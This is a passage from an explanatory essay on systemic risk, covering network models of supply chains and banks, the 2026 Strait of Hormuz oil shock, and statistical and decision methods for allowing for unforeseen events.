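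These simulations show that thresholds can exist, but not that the real world is near one. The simulated epidemic, for example, leaves out the way people change their behaviour when they see danger, such as by cancelling flights. Helbing's remedies make use of such responses. He recommends cutting off failing parts quickly, building in weak points that break safely, like fuses, and keeping backups that work on a different principle from the main system.

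### Fifty inputs and a port

Suppose a factory needs 50 different inputs, and each has one supplier who can deliver 99% of the time. If the suppliers fail independently, the factory has everything it needs 0.99^50, or about 60%, of the time. If each input has a second supplier that is equally reliable and independent, both suppliers of an input fail once in 10,000 times, and the factory has everything it needs 0.9999^50, or about 99.5%, of the time.

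Now suppose that the two suppliers of each input use the same port, and that port closures cause half of each supplier's failures. Each supplier is still 99% reliable, but a port closure stops both.

| How the factory buys its 50 inputs | Chance that it has them all |
|---|---|
| One supplier for each | 60% |
| Two independent suppliers for each | 99.5% |
| Two for each, sharing a port, with a different port for each input | 78% |
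| Two for each, with all 100 suppliers using one port | 99.4% |

The shared ports in the third row remove more than half of the gain from having a second supplier. A single port for everything looks almost as good as full independence, because the chance that one port closes is much lower than the chance that at least one of 50 does. But when that port closes, the factory loses all 50 inputs at once, and so does every other factory that relies on it. A manager who looked only at the factory's own record would have no reason to avoid the port. If every manager chose it, failures would become rarer and much larger, which is what Davies thinks has happened to crises.

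### Supply chains that fail suddenly

Suppliers have suppliers too, so a failure several steps back can stop a factory. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, modelled long chains in which each firm needs m inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. A link between a firm and a supplier works with probability x. If a supplier is able to produce with probability r, its customer is able to produce with probability

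(1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m

Here xr is the chance that a given supplier delivers, and (1 − xr)^n is the chance that all n suppliers of an input fail. The calculation for a chain starts with basic goods that anyone can buy, so r = 1, and the result for each stage becomes the r of the next. The table gives the share of firms that can produce when every firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each input.

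| Chance that a link works | After 5 stages | After 10 stages | After 15 stages | In an endless chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 87% | 83% | 81% | 0% |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | 0.1% | 0% |

In an endless supply chain, the threshold for the reliability of each link is 27/32, or about 84.4%. When reliability falls from just above this threshold to just below it, the share of firms that can produce drops from 79% to zero. A shortage of credit or slower courts could therefore stop all production by making every link slightly less reliable.

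Real chains have a finite number of stages, which limits the damage from a tiny shock. The table shows that over 15 stages, a fall in reliability from 85% to 84% lowers the share of working firms by only about six percentage points, while a fall from 90% to 80% stops almost all of them. So the model gives good reason to expect disproportionate damage from a moderate shock that hits every link, but weaker reason to expect collapse from a tiny one.

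Elliott and colleagues also ask whether firms would let a network get so close to the threshold. Firms can spend money to make their links more reliable, but each firm bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its customers. A firm with very reliable suppliers can also save money by relying on them. Elliott and colleagues prove that, for a range of costs and profits, firms end up at the threshold. A planner who cared about total output would never stop there, because spending a little more would prevent a collapse.

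Small failures sometimes spread a long way. In March 2000 a fire at a Philips chip plant stopped production at the phone maker Ericsson, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business. In 1998 strikes at two General Motors parts plants closed 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants, and cut the company's earnings by $2.83 billion. However, each disruption damaged one company rather than a whole economy.

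The danger in this model comes from customised inputs. A planemaker can't replace a missing engine with one designed for another aircraft, so it depends on a few particular suppliers. Elliott and colleagues compare this with a market in which a firm can buy from any supplier that is still working. The chance that a supplier can produce then drops out of the formula, which becomes (1 − (1 − x)^n)^m. If each link works only 80% of the time, 92% of firms at each stage can still produce, however long the chain is. A shock to a standard good such as wheat or oil should therefore spread less than a shock of the same size to aircraft engines or advanced computer chips.

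### Banks that share losses

Economists disagreed for years about whether lending between banks makes a financial system safer. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that it depends on the size of the shock.

As a simplified example, suppose a bank fails and can't repay its loans from other banks. Ten other banks remain, and each can absorb a loss of 10 before it fails too. A bank that fails passes any loss beyond that 10 to the banks that lent to it. If a whole group of banks fails, their depositors and other outside creditors bear the remaining loss.

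| Who lent to whom | Further failures after a loss of 60 | Further failures after a loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank borrowed from one other, in a ring | 5 | 10 |
| Every bank borrowed equally from all the others | 0 | 10 |
| Two separate groups, with five surviving banks in each | 5 | 5 |

After the small loss, the fully connected system is the safest, because each bank loses 6 and survives. After the large loss, each bank in that system loses 20 and all ten fail. The divided system does worse after the small loss but better after the large one, because half the banks never lent to the others. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which supports an earlier conjecture by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England that dense financial networks are "robust-yet-fragile".

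Dividing the system protects banks, but it doesn't reduce the total loss of 200. In the connected system, the ten banks absorb 100 and outside creditors bear the other 100. In the divided system, five banks absorb 50 and outside creditors bear 150. A government therefore has to choose between protecting depositors and limiting the number of banks that fail.

The financial crisis of 2008 showed that links can also hide a shared exposure. Banks had spread the risk of American mortgages by pooling them and selling shares in the pools. Suppose a pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default. If defaults are independent, the chance of more than 15 defaults is about one in 27,000. Now suppose that house prices fall in one year out of 20, and that the chance of default rises to 25% in such a year. The average chance of default across all years can still be 5%, but the chance of more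 than 15 defaults rises to about one in 20.

A nationwide fall in house prices damages all mortgage pools, so a bank that holds small shares in many of them is less diversified than it looks. The British Academy later explained to the Queen why nobody had foreseen the 2008 financial crisis. Helbing quotes its conclusion that each risk may rightly have looked small, "but the risk to the system as a whole was vast".

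### Trade and the ups and downs of income

Trade protects a country from shocks at home, because firms can buy inputs abroad when a drought or strike reduces domestic production. A common argument against trade is that it makes countries specialise, so a country that sells mostly copper suffers when the copper price falls.

This protection depends on how volatile a country's trading partners are and how closely their shocks are correlated with its own. Suppose a country's production has a standard deviation of 4%, and trade means that half its supply comes from its own production and half from a partner's. If the partner is equally volatile, the standard deviation of the country's supply falls to 2.8% when their shocks are independent, but only to 3.8% when the shocks have a correlation of 0.8. If the shocks are independent but the partner is twice as volatile, it rises to 4.5%.

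*Diversification Through Trade* (Caselli, Koren and colleagues, 2019) estimates how trade affected the volatility of income in 25 countries between 1972 and 2007, using a model with 24 sectors. Volatility was on average 36% lower than it would have been in the model if trade barriers had stayed as high as in the early 1970s, and up to about 80% lower in some countries. Specialisation raised volatility in just over half of the countries, but the benefit of spreading risk across countries was on average eight times as large as the effect of specialisation.

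*Trade Openness and Volatility*, an earlier study by di Giovanni and Levchenko, reached the opposite conclusion using data on 28 manufacturing industries in 61 countries from 1970 to 1999. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of trade openness was associated with a rise in the variance of total output equal to about 17% of the average variance. Greater volatility within industries added 10.2 percentage points and greater specialisation added 13.5. Industries also moved less closely with the rest of their own economy, which subtracted 6.3. The total effect was five times as large in the average developing country as in the average rich one.

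Their methods may explain part of the disagreement. Di Giovanni and Levchenko measured how trade affects an industry's volatility by comparing industries in the same country, which removes anything that affects all of them equally. If trade protects a country from national shocks, it may steady all its industries at once, and this comparison would miss much of that benefit. Caselli and colleagues can include the benefit, but their estimate relies on a model of how firms would have bought and sold under barriers that no longer existed.

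Neither result is strong evidence about rare disasters. Volatility mostly measures ordinary good and bad years, and trade could make those milder while making an occasional crisis worse. Caselli and colleagues ended their analysis in 2007 because their model leaves out the forces behind the financial crisis. This was reasonable for a study of trade in goods, but the 36% figure therefore excludes the worst global recession of the period that followed.

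### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade passed through the strait, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). If tight global links make shocks worse, the effect was likely to appear after this closure.

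Energy analysts warned that oil prices could more than double if the war dragged on (Madhani, *Oil prices are high but could be much worse*, 2026). Some commentators expected $200 a barrel. In April, the IMF warned in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) that the conflict could become the "largest energy crisis in modern times". It also cut its central forecast for world growth in 2026 by 0.2 points to 3.1% (CGTN, 2026). Its adverse scenario had growth of 2.5%, and its severe one had growth of about 2% with inflation near 6%, which the IMF described as close to a global recession.

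The World Bank's June forecast was lower. *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank expected growth of 2.5%, or 1.3% if long energy disruptions combined with financial stress. The World Bank's figures are usually lower than the IMF's because the two add up national economies differently.

The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, did rise sharply, peaking at nearly $120 a barrel, about two-thirds above its pre-war level, according to the World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient*, published in September. By the end of June the price had almost returned to its pre-war level, but it approached its peak again in September as fighting resumed. It was still above $100 in mid-October, according to Lawder (2026) in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, and fell sharply in November.

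World growth held up better than the warnings suggested. By September, forecasters on average expected growth of 2.6% for 2026, only 0.1 percentage points less than in January, although they had raised their inflation forecasts by 0.8 percentage points. The IMF's October growth forecast was 3.1%, the same as its central forecast in April.

The IMF's central forecast has therefore held up so far, and it would be unfair to judge that forecast by the IMF's severe scenario. The severe scenario assumed energy disruption lasting into 2027, and by October the IMF did expect the strait to stay closed until March. But the scenario also assumed that people would lose confidence in stable prices and that credit would tighten. The milder outcome doesn't show how wrong the model would have been if all of this had happened.

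### Why oil didn't reach $200

The forecasts of $200 are easier to test. The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *Requiem for $200 Oil*, says that standard estimates of how buyers respond to prices implied a rise of at most 80%, to about $125. He had published this estimate in March. The usual measure of that response is the elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which buyers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. If the price has to rise until demand matches the remaining supply, then

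new price = old price × (share of supply left)^(−1/e)

Brooks (2026), in *China Doesn't Set Global Oil Prices*, reports that oil flows out of the Gulf fell from 20 million barrels a day before the war to 10 million at the worst point, then recovered to about 15 million by September. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels a day. An elasticity of 0.18 reproduces both his 80% price rise for the worst months and the 33% rise he calculated for September. The table starts from a price of $70 and adds a lower elasticity for comparison.

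| Oil lost, in barrels a day | Price if e = 0.18 | Price if e = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $93 | $117 |
| 10 million | $126 | $201 |
| 20 million | $242 | $652 |

A forecaster could reach $200 by assuming that all the Gulf's exports would disappear, but that ignores the pipelines that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used to bypass the strait. A forecaster could also reach it by assuming that buyers would respond about half as strongly as Brooks expected. Brooks goes too far in saying there was never really a case for $200, because small errors in the elasticity change the forecast price a great deal. Anyone forecasting in March should have given a wide range, though Brooks's central estimate was close to the peak.

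The formula also leaves out oil stocks. According to a Bloomberg analysis relayed in *Why oil didn't hit $200 despite the biggest supply shock in history* (Abul-Enein, 2026), emergency reserves, record American exports, other routes and weaker Chinese demand limited the price rise. Buyers also switched suppliers. South Korea's imports from Saudi Arabia collapsed, but it bought so much oil from Canada and elsewhere, at higher prices, that its total imports barely fell.

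China's role is disputed. It had built up about 1.4 billion barrels of oil reserves by the end of 2025. Madhani describes how drawing on these reserves let China cut imports sharply, and its shift to electric vehicles also helped. Brooks (2026) replies in *China did NOT cap global oil prices* that China imported less only because the strait was closed and the United States was blockading Iran, and that Japan's imports fell by more.

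Brooks's comparison is good evidence that China wasn't trying to steady the market, but the reserves may still have affected prices. Without them, China would probably have bid against other buyers for oil from elsewhere, and its purchases affect the price whatever its motives.

### What the first calculations missed

The IMF's October analysis estimates that the closure would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if suppliers had done nothing to offset it. Rerouted Gulf oil, extra production elsewhere, withdrawals from stockpiles and an economy that uses less oil per unit of output reduced the loss to about 0.3 points, Xinhua reports.

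A modeller who held routes, production and stocks fixed would therefore have overstated the harm about threefold. This is a structural error, like the missing processes that critics of models complain about, but it makes the result too pessimistic. People respond to high prices in ways that a modeller may not anticipate, and many network models exclude these responses by keeping links fixed. Elliott and colleagues, for instance, hold firms' investments in their links constant during a shock. "Threefold" is only a rough guide, however, because the figure of 0.9 is itself a model's estimate of something that never happened.

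The World Bank attributes the resilience to the rapid adjustment of energy markets, quick support from governments, heavy investment in artificial intelligence (AI) and better economic policies in many developing countries. The IMF also thinks AI investment offset much of the damage. The AI investment boom had nothing to do with oil and happened to coincide with the war, so a model of the oil market could not have predicted it. Trade spread the benefit, because countries that make chips and other AI equipment exported more.

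The closure was also a favourable test for the view that links make the world safer, because oil is close to the standard good in Elliott and colleagues' market example. Many buyers can replace one country's oil with another's, although refineries prefer particular grades. The outcome is much weaker evidence about what would happen if war or an earthquake cut off the most advanced chips, which few factories can make. Those chips belong to the supply chain that supported growth in 2026.

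Some countries face large losses that the world average does not show. Between July and October, the IMF cut its forecast for Saudi Arabia by 5 percentage points, and it now expects output there to fall by 3.3%. It expects the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 10%. It lowered its forecasts for about 47% of all economies. Poorer countries that import energy and sell little to the technology industry faced higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes. Silvana Tenreyro, a co-author of Caselli's study and now the IMF's research director, called the outlook "highly uneven", according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

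### Thinner margins

Most of what absorbed the shock can run out. A reserve of 1.4 billion barrels could replace a loss of 10 million barrels a day for only 140 days. In *Global Economy Endures War Shock*, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), the IMF's managing director, wrote in June that the economy appeared to be holding up but that this was "not complacency". That month Axios (2026) warned that the oil market's buffers could run out later in the summer. By October the IMF was warning that oil stocks were falling towards levels at which prices could jump.

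The IMF also thinks that higher energy prices, rising debt costs and concentrated AI investment have left countries less able to absorb another shock (Nordqvist, 2026, *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*). Now 32 economies account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The United States and China make up more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, so a fall in AI spending in either country would affect exporters around the world. As with mortgages before 2008, many countries could find that they all depend on AI spending.

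In the bank example, when every bank lent to every other and could absorb a loss of 10, a total loss of 60 caused no further failures. If an earlier shock had halved this margin, the same loss would bring down all ten banks, because each would lose 6 and could absorb only 5. Surviving one shock is therefore weak evidence that a network would survive another of the same size soon afterwards.

How soon the margins recover depends on the war and the price of oil. On 1 December, Brooks (2026) wrote in *Lessons from 2026* that the war was basically over and that oil prices might fall sharply in 2027, which would make it cheaper to refill stocks. But he also expects AI investment to support markets less in 2027 than it did in 2026.

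## Whether a forecast can allow for what nobody has thought of

A forecaster who accepts that past ranges were too narrow still has to decide how much wider the next one should be. Unknown unknowns make this hard, because nobody can work out the probability of an event nobody has described. Some statisticians and economists think a forecast can still allow for such events. Others would choose policies that need less foresight.

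### Widening ranges by past errors

The simplest remedy is to multiply each range by a factor taken from old forecasting errors. Shlyakhter, in *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, proposes doing this with the records of physical measurements and of population and energy projections described earlier. Those errors already include the effects of past surprises, so the forecaster doesn't need to know what the next one will be. Shlyakhter's formula for large misses implies roughly these factors:

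| Probability the range should have | Factor for physical measurements | Factor for population and energy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 2.3 | 4.8 |

The factor rises with the probability because very large misses were so much more common than the normal curve implies.

Shlyakhter also applied the method to global warming. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. If feedbacks such as extra water vapour add up to f, the warming becomes 1.2/(1 − f). The climate models of about 1990 gave 1.9–5.2°C, which implies values of f from 0.37 to 0.77. Shlyakhter treated this as a 99% range for f. If the errors were normally distributed, warming had about a 1% chance of exceeding 5°C. If they were distributed like the errors in old physical measurements, warming had about the same chance of exceeding 10°C.

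The extra width has not been needed so far. The IPCC's current range of 2–5°C is almost the same as the models' range in 1990. But one case can't show that the factor was wrong, because it was meant to cover rare outcomes.

The US Federal Reserve also uses past errors. Since 2007 its policymakers have said publicly whether they think the outlook for the economy and inflation is more or less uncertain than usual. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explain in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* that "usual" refers to the average size of forecasters' errors over the past 20 years. Policymakers can therefore adjust for present conditions, which a fixed factor doesn't allow.

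Twenty years is a short record of rare events, though. In the earlier example, where one year in 20 is turbulent on average, 36% of 20-year periods contain no turbulent year. A benchmark taken from such a period would be about a third too low.

A default factor also doesn't depend on how good a particular forecast is, as Shlyakhter acknowledges. Economists' ranges for less than a year ahead were already slightly too wide, so widening them would make them worse. Shlyakhter proposes that analysts first calculate the range in the usual way and then state the factor separately, so that readers can remove it.

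The method's main weakness is that it assumes future errors will resemble past ones. If the world is becoming more surprising, a factor taken from calmer decades is too small. But where forecasters have a long record of overprecision, even an outdated factor is probably better than none.

### Counting new kinds of crisis

A forecaster can also count how often something new has turned up. Biologists do this with genetic variants. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) explains that they need the probability of finding unseen variants to decide how many more genomes to sequence. Their usual tool is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

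chance that the next observation is of a new kind = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

For example, if historians have recorded 60 crises and nine are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next is of a new kind is 9/60, or 15%.

This works because each crisis in the record can be compared with the other 59. A crisis would have been new to somebody who knew only the others if it is the only one of its kind in the record, as nine of the 60 are. Somebody who knew 59 of the crises, chosen at random, would therefore have had a 15% chance of finding the remaining one new. The chance that the 61st crisis will be new should be only slightly lower. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that this small bias in the estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of observations.

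The estimate requires no assumption about how common each kind of crisis is, but it is rough with only 60 observations. If six other kinds appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range from almost zero to about 30%.

The estimate is unreliable when the true chance of something new is small. A kind of crisis that makes up 1% of the total has a 55% chance of being absent from a record of 60 crises. If it is absent and every other kind has appeared at least twice, the estimate is exactly zero, although the true chance is 1%. Better statistics can't fully solve this problem. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator has a small relative error for every possible distribution.

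Historians also have to decide what counts as a kind of crisis. COVID-19 is an old kind if the category is pandemics, but a new kind if the category is pandemics that closed most of the world's schools. Broad categories might leave only three one-off crises among the 60, which gives an estimate of 5%, while categories narrow enough to make every crisis unique give an estimate of 100%.

The formula also treats crises as independent draws from a distribution that never changes. People who argue from unprecedented scale say that the distribution does change. Suppose the 15% estimate was correct until now, but new technologies have introduced kinds of crisis that will make up 20% of all future ones. None of these has happened yet, so the record and the estimate stay the same. The true chance that the next crisis will be of a new kind is now 20% + 80% × 15% = 32%, more than twice the estimate.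 The estimate would rise to reflect this only after some of these crises had happened.

Counting new kinds can test the argument from scale. If the distribution is fixed, new kinds should on average appear less often as the list grows. A steady or rising rate over a long period would suggest that the process is changing. J. R. McNeill made no such count, and a historian who tried would have to fix the categories in advance to avoid choosing ones that favour the conclusion.

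Even a perfect estimate would show only how often new kinds of crisis occur, and one of them might cause most of the harm.

### A share for "something else"

Many forecasters list the outcomes they can think of and hold back some probability, say 10%, for "something else". The harder task is working out how that should change the forecast. A modeller can estimate the effects of a war in the Persian Gulf, but not those of an unnamed event, which might raise growth or lower it.

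Part of the problem is how to revise a forecast when somebody discovers a possibility it left out. The economists Karni and Vierø propose a rule for this in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010). In standard probability theory, learning removes possibilities, and the remaining ones keep their relative probabilities. If you learn that a fair die has not landed on six, the probability of each other number rises from 1/6 to 1/5. Karni and Vierø apply the same principle in reverse, so that adding a possibility lowers the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion. If a forecaster gives 20% to a recession, 50% to slow growth and 30% to a boom, then thinks of a fourth outcome and gives it 10%, the other three fall to 18%, 45% and 27%.

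People can discover a new action, a new consequence or a new link between the two. French doctors in Panama in the nineteenth century stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but not that one could lead to the other. Modellers can be surprised in the same way, because a model can include two quantities but lack the equation that connects them.

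Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should get. They acknowledge this and reply that standard theory doesn't determine anyone's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a forecaster who needs to know how much probability to reserve for possibilities nobody has thought of.

*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that somebody who knows the chance of a newly discovered event can calculate all the other probabilities, provided that the results of different actions are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for groundwater pollution from fracking and fires from imported liquefied gas, but not for catching HIV from a needle and catching it from sex, because both depend on how common the virus is. Most global risks are more like the HIV example,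 since the same recession or war affects many of them.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, reject the proportional rule as a general requirement because a new idea can change what the existing evidence supports. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair, not just that they are close friends. Somebody then points out that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. An affair now looks less likely relative to friendship, but the proportional rule would keep the ratio between their probabilities fixed. Similarly, if scientists discovered a new process that thins clouds, they might reasonably lower the probability of some explanations for the heat of 2023 more than others.

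Steele and Stefánsson defend a rule for people who expect to discover something. Suppose you give 40% to sun, 40% to cloud and 20% to some other weather that you can't name. If you expect to give the third outcome 30% on average once you can name it, you should give it 30% now. The rule applies only if you expect your later judgment to be at least as good as today's. It makes your beliefs consistent, but someone who starts with 2% or 40% also satisfies it if they expect to give the same probability, on average, later.

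The size of the share matters most when one option is much less familiar than the others. Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to offset climate change. Even if a government preferred the technique in every outcome it could describe, it could still reasonably refuse to use it because of the outcomes it hadn't thought of.

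Suppose the named outcomes of using the technique are worth 10 on average, and not using it is worth 0. If "something else" has a probability of 10%, refusing is right when the unnamed outcomes are worth less than −90 on average. If the probability is 2%, they would have to be worth less than −490. Nobody can measure the probability or the value of the unnamed outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a policymaker might reason from history, because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often been harmful. But further warming is also unprecedented, so refusing has unnamed outcomes too.

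In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), Karni and Vierø present a later model that gives the unknown a value reflecting whether a person fears it or finds it exciting. They also point out that a discovery can increase the sense of ignorance. Mapping the Earth left less of it to explore, but discovering DNA's structure raised questions nobody could have asked before. Finding one unknown unknown therefore doesn't always justify making a smaller allowance for the rest.

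### Giving up exact probabilities

If nobody can justify a figure for the chance of a surprise, forecasters could stop giving exact probabilities. In *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, Parker and Risbey argue that a statement of uncertainty should match what the scientist believes and cover every important source of doubt. In their example, an official will adopt a policy only if some event has a probability above 65%, and goes ahead because a report puts it at 70%. If the scientists believed only that the probability was between 60% and 80%, the official might have waited had the report said so.

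Parker and Risbey list several forms that a statement can take, from the most exact to the least:

- a full probability curve
- a range with an exact probability, such as 95%
- a range with a loose probability, such as 60–90%
- a range of plausible values with no probability
- a rough order of magnitude
- only the direction of change
- an admission that almost nothing is known

They say scientists should express uncertainty in the most exact form they can defend. Someone who gives a full probability curve should be able to explain its shape and why its 5% and 95% points lie where they do. They also suggest imagining that the true value is 10% above the top of the range. If it is easy to explain how that might happen, the range is too narrow. They criticise UKCP09, the British climate projections, for giving exact probabilities for changes in rainfall on London's wettest summer day in the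 2080s.

Parker and Risbey argue that scientists can allow for unknown unknowns by judging where they are more likely, even without being able to say what they are. The risk is higher when a system is complex, when scientists know little about it or overrate what they know, when it has surprised them before, and when it is entering new conditions. Taking an aspirin for a familiar headache carries almost no such risk. The risk is higher for the climate, which is complex, only partly understood and changing fast, and scientists have already been surprised by the ozone hole.

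This list is useful for comparing forecasts. A forecast of next year's global temperature, for example, has fewer of these problems than a projection of local rainfall in 2080. The list is less useful for deciding how wide a forecast's range should be, because nearly every long-range global projection has several of these problems and nobody knows how much each one should widen the range.

The IPCC used judgment to lower its confidence in the models' 90% range, giving it a probability of only 66% or more. If the whole reduction allowed for surprises that would put the truth outside the range, 66% would imply a 27% chance of such a surprise, because 0.9 × 0.73 ≈ 0.66. Parker and Risbey complain that the panel often left unclear whether such reductions covered unknown unknowns or only known gaps in the models, and why it didn't reduce the probability further, to 50%. They mention the statistician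 Leonard Smith's proposal that modellers publish the "probability of a big surprise" next to their range, which would make this clearer.

Looser statements may be more honest, but they make a forecaster's overconfidence harder to detect. If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 60–80%, and only 40 of them happen, the forecaster was almost certainly wrong. But no number of misses would contradict a range that the forecaster called only "plausible".

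### Policies for many futures

If an official will act only when a probability is above 65%, an estimate of 60% to 80% doesn't settle whether to act. Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making for such cases of deep uncertainty. The analyst simulates each policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions, without giving any combination a probability. A policy's regret in each simulated future is how much worse it does than the best available policy would have done. The analyst looks for a policy with low regret in nearly all futures and uses a computer to find what its worst cases have in common. The analyst then changes the policy to deal with those cases and runs the simulations again.

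Suppose a city is choosing a sea wall. The table gives the total cost of building the wall plus flood damage, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Slow sea-level rise | Medium rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 40 | 150 | 80 |
| High wall | 60 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Low wall on foundations strong enough for a high one | 20 | 45 | 85 | 15 |

The wall that can be raised later is not the cheapest option at any of the three rates of sea level rise, but it is always close. If medium rise has a probability of 30%, this wall has the lowest average cost whenever the probability of fast rise is between about 11% and 59%, so the city doesn't have to agree on whether the true figure is 20% or 50%. If the sea rises slowly, the wall costs an extra $10 billion.

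Critics can object that whoever chooses the futures will have the same blind spots. Suppose the heavy foundations block the drains, and the city floods from the inland side. The total cost is then $30 billion with the low wall, $80 billion with the high one and $180 billion with the one that can be raised. The largest regret of the recommended wall, the one that can be raised, increases from $15 billion to $150 billion, and the high wall becomes the most robust choice. No number of simulations would reveal this if nobody had included drainage in the model.

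Steele and Stefánsson see scenario planning as an attempt to cover the extremes, so that later discoveries only fill in details between them. For future emissions, analysts might combine very high and very low population growth with very fast and very slow technical change. Steele and Stefánsson warn that this can fail if a discovery changes the value of the options more than the analysts expected, or involves a factor they had not considered.

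Analysts can partly avoid the problem by starting from effects instead of causes. A city can ask how it would manage for two weeks without electricity, whatever the reason. Nobody can list every possible cause, but many of them do damage in a few familiar ways, such as cutting off power, food, credit or labour. This approach would not have helped with the ozone layer, because both the cause and the effect were unfamiliar.

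The economist Lars Peter Hansen, in *Why policymakers need to form decisions around what they don't know*, also tries to allow for models that nobody has written down. In work with Thomas Sargent, he surrounds each known model with a cloud of unknown ones that fit the data nearly as well. He then looks for policies that depend little on the details of any one model. Some people object that so much caution leads to inaction, but Hansen answers that in several macroeconomic examples it leads to policies that work well across a range of views. An economist using this method still has to choose the size of the cloud, and past data offer little guidance on that choice for conditions nobody has observed.

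### Reserves, spare capacity and breaks

Governments and firms can also spend less on predicting shocks and more on getting through them. Steele and Stefánsson compare this kind of caution to defensive driving, since a driver who can't see the potholes can still leave room to react. For an economy, that means stocks of food and fuel, spare capacity in hospitals and power plants, and mechanisms that cut off a failing part before the failure spreads, as Helbing recommends.

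Reserves cost money even in years when nobody needs them. At $70 a barrel, the 1.4 billion barrels of oil that China had stored by the end of 2025 were worth $98 billion. At an interest rate of 4%, tying up that money costs about $4 billion a year, not counting the cost of the tanks. If a severe shortage comes once in 20 years on average, the reserve has to prevent about $80 billion of damage each time to pay for itself. If it comes once in 50 years, the reserve has to prevent about $200 billion.

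A government therefore still needs a probability to decide how much oil to store, but only the probability of a shortage from any cause. The past is a better guide to that than to the chance of a particular war.

Reserves can also be the wrong kind. Before COVID-19, the British government had stockpiled enough influenza drugs for about half the population. These drugs didn't work against a coronavirus, but masks, hospital beds and money helped. A general reserve covers more surprises but is often less effective against the danger a government foresees.

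Countries can save money by sharing reserves. Suppose each of ten countries has a 5% chance a year of a crisis in which it needs 100 units of grain. If each keeps its own stock, they need 1,000 units in total. If their crises are independent, a shared stock of 200 is enough in about 99% of years. But if one shock hits all ten at once, the shared stock covers only a fifth of what they need. Closer links between countries make a reserve easier to share, but they also make it more likely that every country will need it at the same time.

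Breaks have a different drawback, because they block help as well as harm. In 2007 and 2008 several countries, including India and Vietnam, restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers. The restrictions helped push the world price of rice to about three times its earlier level within months, and importing countries had to pay it.

In the bank example from the previous section, dividing the network into two groups saved five banks after the large loss but caused five failures after the small one. Small losses are usually more common than large ones, so a permanent division could cause more failures over time than it prevented. Regulators would do better to leave the banks connected and cut the links only in a large crisis. But they would have to recognise the crisis within days or hours, perhaps before anyone knew its cause. Banks that expected the cut would also have a reason to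 withdraw their money first.
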